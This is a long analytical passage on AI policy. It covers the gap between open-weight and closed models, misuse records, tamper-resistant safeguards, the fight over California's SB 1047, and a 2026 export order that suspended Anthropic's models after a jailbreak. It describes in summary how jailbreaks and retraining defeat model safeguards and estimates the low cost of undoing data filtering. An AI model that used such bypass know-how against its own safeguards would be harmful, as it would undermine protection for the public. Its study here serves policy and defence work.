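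Chinese open-weight models are also exempt from the American safety tests, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). The exemption matters less than it sounds, since a voluntary American scheme could hardly make a company in Beijing submit its model early. Officials can download and test the weights on the day of release, like anyone else, but the results would come too late to prevent the release.

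The US government has also not banned Chinese models. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, but that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. DeepSeek had still not been listed by October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) instead describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

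China's position on open-weight models is less settled than its companies' releases suggest. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, but also for more awareness of risk and for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as an unresolved tension. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights whenever it chose, so it evidently judged the releases so far acceptable. Webster thinks that cyber threats to Chinese interests might change its mind, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because China already monitors its internet closely.

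Beijing has at least considered limits. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported talks in July with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Moonshot AI still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

Webster also suggests that a shortage of chips gives companies a reason to release their models openly. These companies struggle to serve many users while also training their next models, and an open release wins them attention without requiring them to run the model for everybody. Export controls on chips may therefore be encouraging the open releases that many supporters of those controls want to limit.

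### How far behind open models are

The usual way to measure how far open models trail closed ones is to take an open model's test score and find when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

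How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the date and the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the gap has grown by a day each day since. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those whose questions stay private. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

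| What the test measures | Gap between open and closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Ergo) | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months (GLM-5.2) | AISI |
| Hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |

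The Epoch AI figures come from *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings. AISI's numbers suggest that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models has narrowed, but AISI warned against assuming that open models would match the large jump closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's later figure is longer, but it comes from different tests, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed. An advocate worried about cyberattacks should still plan for a gap of roughly half a year, because the three-month figure is for general ability.

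People who confuse the two measures can misjudge a forecast. In May 2026 Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared this forecast with the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 ten weeks later. Kimi K3 came close to the best models in general ability, which seemed to refute the forecast, but American and British government testers rated Chinese models' hacking skills as well behind. Epoch AI's October figure falls at the bottom of Amodei's range, so the forecast held up reasonably well.

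Restricting a model can be worthwhile even if open-weight models catch up within half a year. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was released in August. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that restricting such a model is pointless when open ones are so close behind. That would be right if the aim were to keep the capability from attackers permanently, but a restriction can also aim to give defenders a head start, and this one gave them about four months.

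### What an American limit would remove

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, lists the most important open releases since 2023. Sorting them by the developer's country shows how quickly the field moved:

| Year | American | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2026, to August | 0 | 0 | 4 |

This is one researcher's selection, and it ends before Ergo, but it suggests that an American limit in 2023 would have covered half the important releases and all of Meta's. The limit might also have slowed the Chinese developers, since DeepSeek's first language model largely copied the design of Meta's Llama. Nobody can say by how much, and DeepSeek could have learned much from published papers without the weights.

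For a limit adopted today, Raschka's figures allow a direct estimate. Suppose that it had been in force before the latest models came out, and that no other developer changed its plans:

| Whose releases the limit stops | Best open model on 3 December 2026 | Days behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 |
| American developers' | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 |
| Chinese developers' | Ergo, or a better model from a third country | 177 at most |

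The American limit removes Ergo but does not affect the best model anyone can download. Stopping the Chinese releases would gain up to 84 days, but only the Chinese government can do that. If both countries stopped, the supply of the most capable new models would depend on developers elsewhere, and every model already published would remain in circulation. The forecast that domestic restrictions reduce the supply of capable open weights is therefore correct about the number of models but, for now, not about the capability of the best one. Domestic restrictions would again limit the best available model if an American company took the lead or the Chinese government stopped its own developers from releasing open weights.

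Figures on use point the same way, though they are weaker evidence. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024. In the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens:

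111 ÷ 210 ≈ 53%

American models processed 19 trillion, or 9%. Both counts seem to cover only the nine busiest models, so the true shares are probably higher.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who shop around for a model. The data leave out requests sent directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, consumer apps, and everything that companies run on their own machines, so 53% is not China's share of the world market. Heavy use also doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. One cheap DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion of those tokens, and Yicai Global notes that foreign rivals remain strong in the work that customers pay most for. The traffic mainly shows that customers who lost access to American open models would have other models to use.

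A startup that can't download Ergo may choose a Chinese model that refuses less. The switch makes no difference for determined attackers, who can strip the safeguards from either model. But built-in safeguards matter for careless or curious users, so a restriction that moved many of them to a model with weaker safeguards could leave the public slightly less safe.

### One release and the whole stock

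Supporters of openness often want a release judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing public models, search engines and textbooks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for this standard and found that most studies of misuse had not met it. Ergo looks nearly harmless by this test because a stronger open model came out four weeks earlier. Ergo could still add risk if it were unusually good at something dangerous that the general index hardly measures.

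The standard is right for judging a single decision, but it gives strange results when many developers apply it at once. Suppose five companies are each about to publish an equally capable model, and that having any one of them in public leads to ten serious attacks a year. Each company can truthfully say that the other four will publish anyway, so its own release adds nothing:

sum of the five marginal risks = 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0

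risk of the whole stock = 10 attacks a year

A limit on four of the companies would also prevent none of the ten attacks, while a limit on all five would prevent all of them. A critic who calls an American limit useless and an advocate who calls open weights dangerous can therefore both be right, because the critic is judging the effect of restricting only some of the companies and the advocate is judging the combined effect of all five companies' releases.

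Comparing each model with earlier ones can also let risk build up. If every new release is 10% more dangerous than the best open model before it, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the danger has grown about 2.6-fold. OpenAI made a careful comparison of this kind before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. It remained weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and they judged that it might be slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. A regulator could limit the buildup by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what an amateur could do in 2023.

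### Misuse on record

The tests of GLM-5.3 show how somebody could misuse it, but they aren't evidence that anybody has. The clearest record of large-scale misuse involves image generators. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month and judged nearly 3,000 of them to be criminal images of child abuse. Offenders made such images by running open models on their own computers, where no company could stop them.

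Hackers have used open language models as well. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used an open-weight Alibaba model to generate commands to run on victims' machines, and linked it with moderate confidence to a Russian military hacking group. A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, built around one of the gpt-oss models, but it turned out to be a university research prototype.

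These are serious crimes, but they fall far short of the catastrophes that advocates fear, and they don't show that open models are worse than closed ones. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, a closed model, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic knew this because it could monitor its own service.

That difference makes counts of known cases misleading. If investigators noticed half of all misuse of closed models but only a twentieth of the misuse of open ones, ten known cases of each would mean:

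closed models: 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 cases

open models: 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 cases

Nobody knows what share of attacks is detected, so critics can't treat the short list of known attacks as proof of safety any more than advocates can assume that many others went undetected. Police who seize suspects' computers could provide better evidence, as could companies that host open models, by reporting what they block.

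The hosts matter because the best open models are large. Webster notes that running one at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so for now many users rent it from hosts who could monitor them. The protection this gives doesn't last long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the abilities of frontier models within a year.

### Safeguards that survive a download

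If developers could build safeguards that users can't remove, much of the argument for restricting releases would disappear. Most attempts add a protective stage at the end of training. In work presented in 2025, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two of these methods and found that small changes in how an attacker retrained the model could defeat them. The original tests had overstated how strong the safeguards were.

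Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed texts relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required and did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood.

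That is a real advance, though the usual formula for training compute shows how small an attack it covers:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At the 2024 price of $155 million for 10²⁶ operations, this costs about $19. Small training runs are less efficient, and a larger model would cost more to retrain, but a funded group could still easily afford the computing. An attacker would probably find it harder to assemble the right texts and know which of them are correct. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, so filtering does little against a person who already has the documents.

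Biological models have a similar weakness. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. James Black and colleagues (2025) retrained it on some of the missing sequences and restored part of the ability the filtering had removed.

A duty to filter training data would help most against biological weapons and much less against hacking, the area where testers have measured the progress of open models most closely. A chatbot can be useful to almost everyone without knowing how to make a pathogen more infectious. But finding a flaw in a program takes similar skills to repairing one, so filtering out the first would probably make a model much worse at coding.

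## Judging the political effects of campaigns and new government powers

An advocate can correctly predict how a rule would affect AI companies and still misjudge how the campaign for it will affect politics. Campaigns make enemies as well as allies, and a defeat can either hurt or help the next bill. Officials who hear that a technology is dangerous may also act on the warning in ways nobody asked for. The best American examples are California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and a federal order that took Anthropic's two most capable models offline for 18 days in June 2026.

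### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have made developers of the largest models publish a safety plan, pay for yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. They would also have had to take reasonable care not to enable catastrophes such as a biological attack or the sabotage of critical infrastructure.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators had made many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Californian Democrats in Congress. According to Kohler and Klaus, supporters argued that the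 bill only turned existing promises into law, since most leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 but promised to work on a replacement. He set up an expert group whose leaders included Li, and Wiener used its findings to write SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026.

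These laws require much less than the bills that preceded them. SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of training a model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model it covered, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The first version of New York's law had fines of $10 million to $30 million, and the final version caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

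### Whether the campaign helped or hurt

Two months after the veto, Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the campaign had backfired politically. Leicht wrote that SB 1047 had left behind "a galvanized opposition to AI safety policy" whose members now knew one another and knew which attacks worked. He expected them to return as soon as anyone proposed another safety bill, and to be more effective. He also doubted that two years of advocacy had done much to raise the chance of a comprehensive safety law by 2028.

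The prediction about the next bill did badly. SB 53 passed within a year, Anthropic endorsed it, and the other large companies opposed it much less strongly. This is weak evidence against the prediction, though, because SB 53 required so little.

The prediction of organised opposition was more accurate. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, an election fund with more than $100 million. It announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

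An AI political fund of some kind would probably have formed without SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz had already helped finance Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, and one of Fairshake's strategists went on to help run Leading the Future. Investors had just seen this method work for cryptocurrency, so they had good reason to try it for AI. The fight over the bill in California probably sped up the creation of Leading the Future and gave its donors a shared grievance.

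Alternatively, SB 1047 may have made it easier to pass the laws that followed. Experiments suggest that people are more likely to agree to a modest request after refusing a larger one. In a 1975 study, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for a day, and 17% agreed. Among students who had first refused to counsel young offenders every week for two years, 50% agreed to the zoo trip. Newsom fits this pattern because he refused a demanding bill and then signed a modest one, but his situation, with a staff of lawyers to advise him, was very different from that of students approached on campus.

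The evidence that SB 1047 prepared the way for later laws is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it provoked Leading the Future's election spending. The same senator wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and for the second bill he used the findings of a group that was set up because the first was vetoed. Only timing connects SB 1047 to the spending. However, the later laws were disclosure laws, and most leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. If Leading the Future helps to defeat a strong federal law before 2028, the campaign for SB 1047 could still turn out to have done safety advocates more harm than good.

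### Preemption and the midterms

Opponents of state laws also tried preemption, the use of federal law to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to one. In an executive order that December, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

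SB 1047 was at most a small cause of these attempts. State legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects such as faked images and discrimination in hiring, and only a handful concerned catastrophes. An industry facing that many bills would have wanted a single federal rule even without SB 1047.

The 2026 midterms can't show which side's money worked. Democrats won the House in a landslide, but funds on both sides of the AI dispute backed candidates from both parties. A fund's success rate also says little, for the same reason that the Texas seat count did. Suppose a fund supports 50 candidates, 45 of whom would have won without it, and 46 win:

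success rate = 46 ÷ 50 = 92%

effect = 46 − 45 = 1 seat

Campaign spending may have most of its influence before anyone votes. A legislator who has seen $10 million spent against a colleague may quietly drop a bill, which election results wouldn't show. A better measure would be how many legislators sponsor a safety bill one year and decline to the next, particularly if researchers compared those in competitive seats with those in safe ones.

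### What opponents predicted

Opponents made forecasts too. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned Wiener that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Others predicted that the bill would devastate the open models that small firms depend on. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can test these forecasts directly, and the growth of California's AI industry since then doesn't prove that opponents were right to stop it.

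The forecast of an exodus was weak from the start because moving offices out of California would not have exempted a company from the bill. Wiener pointed out that it covered any developer doing business in the state, so a company could have escaped only by giving up its Californian customers. There is little sign of companies leaving under the milder SB 53, and Anthropic was still based in San Francisco when its models went offline.

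The forecast about small firms confused direct harm with indirect harm. SB 1047 applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, and Salib notes that very few startups have that much to spend. But a startup can still suffer if a large company stops publishing a model that the startup builds on. That risk was real, and something like it happened without the bill. On Lambert's list of important open releases, American entries fell to zero in the first eight months of 2026. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its opponents would have blamed it for the decline.

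Kohler and Klaus also record a warning about a patchwork of overlapping state rules. That warning has been mostly wrong for frontier models so far, since New York rewrote its law to match California's. Salib had predicted in June 2025 that states would find it easier to copy one another than to invent incompatible rules.

Supporters' forecasts deserve the same check. During the SB 1047 debate, Anthropic warned of serious misuse in "as little as 1-3 years". About 15 months later, it reported the Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude, which fits the forecast for hacking reasonably well. The warning also drew on Anthropic's work with biodefence experts, but no comparable biological attack is known.

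### When a good criticism is a bad reason to reject a bill

In 2025, Salib responded to critics who agreed that AI might soon cause a disaster. The law professor Kevin Frazier had opposed the RAISE Act, arguing that its fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, New York's attorney general had limited resources, terms such as "appropriate" were vague, and there might be too few qualified auditors. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had made similar objections to SB 1047. Salib mostly accepted these points but replied that they apply to almost any law, since every statute contains vague terms, every regulator has a limited budget, and any fixed cost is a greater burden on a small firm.

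A critic who wants to reduce the danger has to show that rejecting the bill leads to something better. Suppose the bill on offer would prevent ten units of harm and an improved one would prevent 15. If rejecting the first is the only way to get the second:

chance of the better bill needed to justify rejection = 10 ÷ 15 ≈ 67%

Delay makes rejecting the first bill harder to justify. If the better bill arrives halfway through the period that matters, it prevents only 7.5 units, so rejecting the first bill is a mistake even if the second is certain to follow. Salib thought delay was very harmful because language models had gone from curiosities to elite programmers in four years.

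Legislators have reason to vote against a bill if it does harm or if passing it makes a better one less likely. Fines that are slightly too low are a reason to amend the bill instead. The same reasoning applies to advocates who reject a weak bill while they wait for a strong one.

Salib expected that if bills like these failed, worse laws or none would follow. After SB 1047 failed, California had no frontier-model law for a year and then passed a lighter one, without most of the original duties. Opposing the bill helped critics who wanted lighter rules, but not those who mainly wanted to prevent catastrophes.

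Salib also predicted that the federal government would not act on AI safety any time soon, because the Trump administration was openly hostile to it. Congress did not act in the following year, but the Commerce Department did, in a way that hardly anyone had forecast.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version.

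The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation on frontier models |
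| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions |
| 23 June | A customer with employees in Canada sues |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations, and Anthropic's foreign staff, use Mythos 5 |
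| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The dispute had begun when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws.

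Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic has a stake in the results, but its tests are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government published nothing comparable. The exact requests may matter less than whether the same trick would have unlocked more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic says it did not.

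Anthropic got its models back by training a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised officials earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick, in a post on X, described the two weeks of talks as a way to ensure "alignment" with American interests.

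### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an item that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick gave that danger as the reason. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the 2018 power before.

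The legal difficulty is that users of Fable 5 send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but never receive the model. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that something has to be released, and that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access doesn't count. Commerce could answer that rivals can copy a model's abilities by distillation. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version they run, and the rules on foreigners inside the country exempt that version.

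Commerce's record also weakens its legal case. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three official opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had it. The order also covered Britons and Canadians, whose countries are not among those named in the regulation on military intelligence. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the customer sued, which left a court little time to rule on these issues.

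One defence of the order is that officials who fear a dangerous leak should stop access first and settle the technical dispute later, a view the export lawyer Loveless (2026) describes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have long covered software and know-how as well as goods. Stopping access first is reasonable in a short emergency, provided that officials then settle the dispute quickly and say what they found.

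### Who advertised against it

Competitors acted quickly, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 a day after the shut-off. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that Z.ai's founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and stressed how open the new model was. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, the following day. Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, reported that the Beijing firm 360 Security offered a tool for finding software flaws that the firm said rivalled Mythos.

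In Tokyo, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Fugu passes tasks to a changing pool of other companies' models. If one supplier disappears, it can switch to others, but an order covering every leading American developer would have hurt it too.

After the US blocked Anthropic's latest models, the Canadian developer Cohere reported a "huge number" of enquiries from businesses and governments (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). France's Mistral had been warning for a year that American companies control access to their models. The US order made that argument easier to understand, according to a Chinese report (凤凰网科技, 2026, *美管制Anthropic正中对手下怀*).

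Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the launches as responses to the order and expect a lasting loss of trust. The marketing certainly responded to the order, but a model like GLM-5.2 can't be trained in a day, so its development must have started earlier. Enquiries also don't show that customers signed contracts, and a customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to Anthropic's older models or to OpenAI's. The loss of trust may be real, but measuring it would require figures on how many foreign customers moved their spending and stayed away after 1 July. Any who moved to GLM-5.2 increased the risk of misuse, because it refused none of the hazardous tasks in SaferAI's tests.

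### Repurposing, or safety done badly

Keeping hacking tools from foreign intelligence services is close to what Congress intended in 2018, so the order's stated aim did not repurpose the law. The order's reach is harder to defend, because officials stretched a rule about military intelligence in named countries to cover nearly all foreigners, and for two weeks also cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to repair software. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

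Some people saw the June order as revenge against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had responded to that refusal by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Other evidence suggests the order wasn't revenge. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the controls lasted less than three weeks, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

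Officials probably had a legitimate safety concern but handled it badly, and a grudge could easily have affected their decision. Outsiders can't tell how much it did, and this is hard to find out when the government acts through a private letter and publishes no standard. The power itself therefore left room for officials to use it for other purposes, whatever Lutnick's motives were.

Days earlier, Anthropic's Amodei had argued that government should be able to block unsafe models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The order is some evidence of how officials use a blocking power without that protection, but weaker evidence of how they would use a statute with published tests and a right of appeal. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that, without broader safety rules, one-off private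 orders may be the only tool Commerce has. If so, the government can still intervene in model releases when safety legislation is defeated, but may have only cruder ways to do it.

Dean Ball speculated that some people who fear AI might welcome the order because it could slow development. It had little such effect, since Anthropic lost 18 days of sales and other developers carried on. Advocates who want a cautious company to stay ahead would count Anthropic's lost sales as a setback. Graylin and Rosenwasser warn that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the leading laboratories' engineers out of their own models. But their figure of up to 70% counts everyone born abroad, and the order exempted citizens and permanent residents. The order still shut out some of the staff who might have fixed the jailbreak.

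### Whether the warnings invited the order

Anthropic had told the public for months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the company had brought the order on itself: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand."

The warnings probably made the order more likely. An official who hears of a jailbreak will worry more about a model whose maker has described it as a powerful hacking tool. If the government really left equally capable rivals alone at first, either the publicity or the feud could explain it. But the Amazon report was the immediate trigger, and it would have worried officials even if Anthropic had said less.

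Keeping quiet would also have had a drawback. The restricted release of the earlier Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, and recruiting them would have been hard without explaining what the model could do. The worse effect may be on the next developer, which now has a reason to describe its model's dangers in milder terms. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 depend on companies writing frankly about risk. If developers publish vaguer accounts of their models' hacking ability after June 2026 than before, while independent testers find that ability rising, the order has probably led them to disclose less.

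### Allies and reputations

Coalitions create a similar problem, because allies' reputations affect how people see a proposal. Leicht thought the actors' union had made it easier for opponents of SB 1047 to portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI to protect jobs. In Europe, advocates ended up defending the whole AI Act, a huge law full of other groups' demands, because they wanted to save its coverage of general-purpose models. Critics also accused advocates of helping the leading developers capture their regulator when the advocates' proposals resembled what those companies wanted.

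The same breadth saved the state laws in 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the final move against the ten-year ban, was mainly concerned about children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Republican governors and attorneys general also objected. Few of these people were worried about human extinction, but without them New York and Illinois might have been unable to pass their laws. A coalition against a bill is easier to build than a coalition for one, because its members only have to agree to oppose it. An advocate who forecasts that the same allies will support a frontier-model law should ask what each of them would want added to it.

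Warnings also affect advocates' reputations. Leicht argued that talk of AI-assisted pathogens had made some officials think the danger was more urgent than the evidence supported, and that advocates lost credibility when early studies found little effect. He would have preferred that advocates put more effort into institutions such as the government AI safety institutes, which attract less opposition than binding rules. That advice has held up fairly well. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the American institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 its researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

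## Assessing a new proposal from start to finish

Past cases suggest forecasting an AI bill's effects in a fixed order and writing down each answer before starting on the next:

1. State the goal and how to measure it.
2. Write out the causal path from the rule to the goal.
3. Describe what would happen without the rule.
4. Find precedents, including ones that worked.
5. List how companies, rivals and officials will respond, with an early sign of each response.
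6. Estimate a range of results that includes harm.
7. Check which effects a later government could reverse.
8. Set a review date and name the result that would change the verdict.

Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan for slowing AI development is a useful proposal to test this on, because Congress hasn't acted on it and nobody knows how it would turn out.

### The plan, the letter and the charge of capture

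AI companies use their newest models to help build the next ones, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Willison (2026), the letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. As Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now. Their signatures therefore don't count as support for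 any particular law.

Amodei went further on 30 November with an outline for a federal law. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company who have roughly an employee's access. The government could block dangerous training or releases.

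Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Some people who favour regulation are also suspicious. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

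Outsiders can't check Amodei's motives, but a charge of regulatory capture also implies that the law would burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. It's not obvious that an equal wait for every frontier developer would do that, and startups that don't train frontier models wouldn't have to wait. A company hoping for a friendly regulator would probably also want Congress to override state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes broad preemption and any weakening of liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes those passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The charge is more plausible for audits and evaluators, since their cost would weigh most on the smallest frontier developers. If Sacks is right, Anthropic's lead over its American competitors should grow after the law takes effect.

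### Goal, path and counterfactual

Amodei wants to prevent models from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding, and to give safety work time to catch up. A suitable measure is the number of extra months of useful safety work that developers do before AI can do nearly all office jobs. The causal path is:

a compulsory wait → the next model arrives later → developers use the time to study the new model → they fix faults they would otherwise have missed → a smaller chance of losing control

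An extra two months of study helps only if researchers know how to find the faults that matter. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that they do. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

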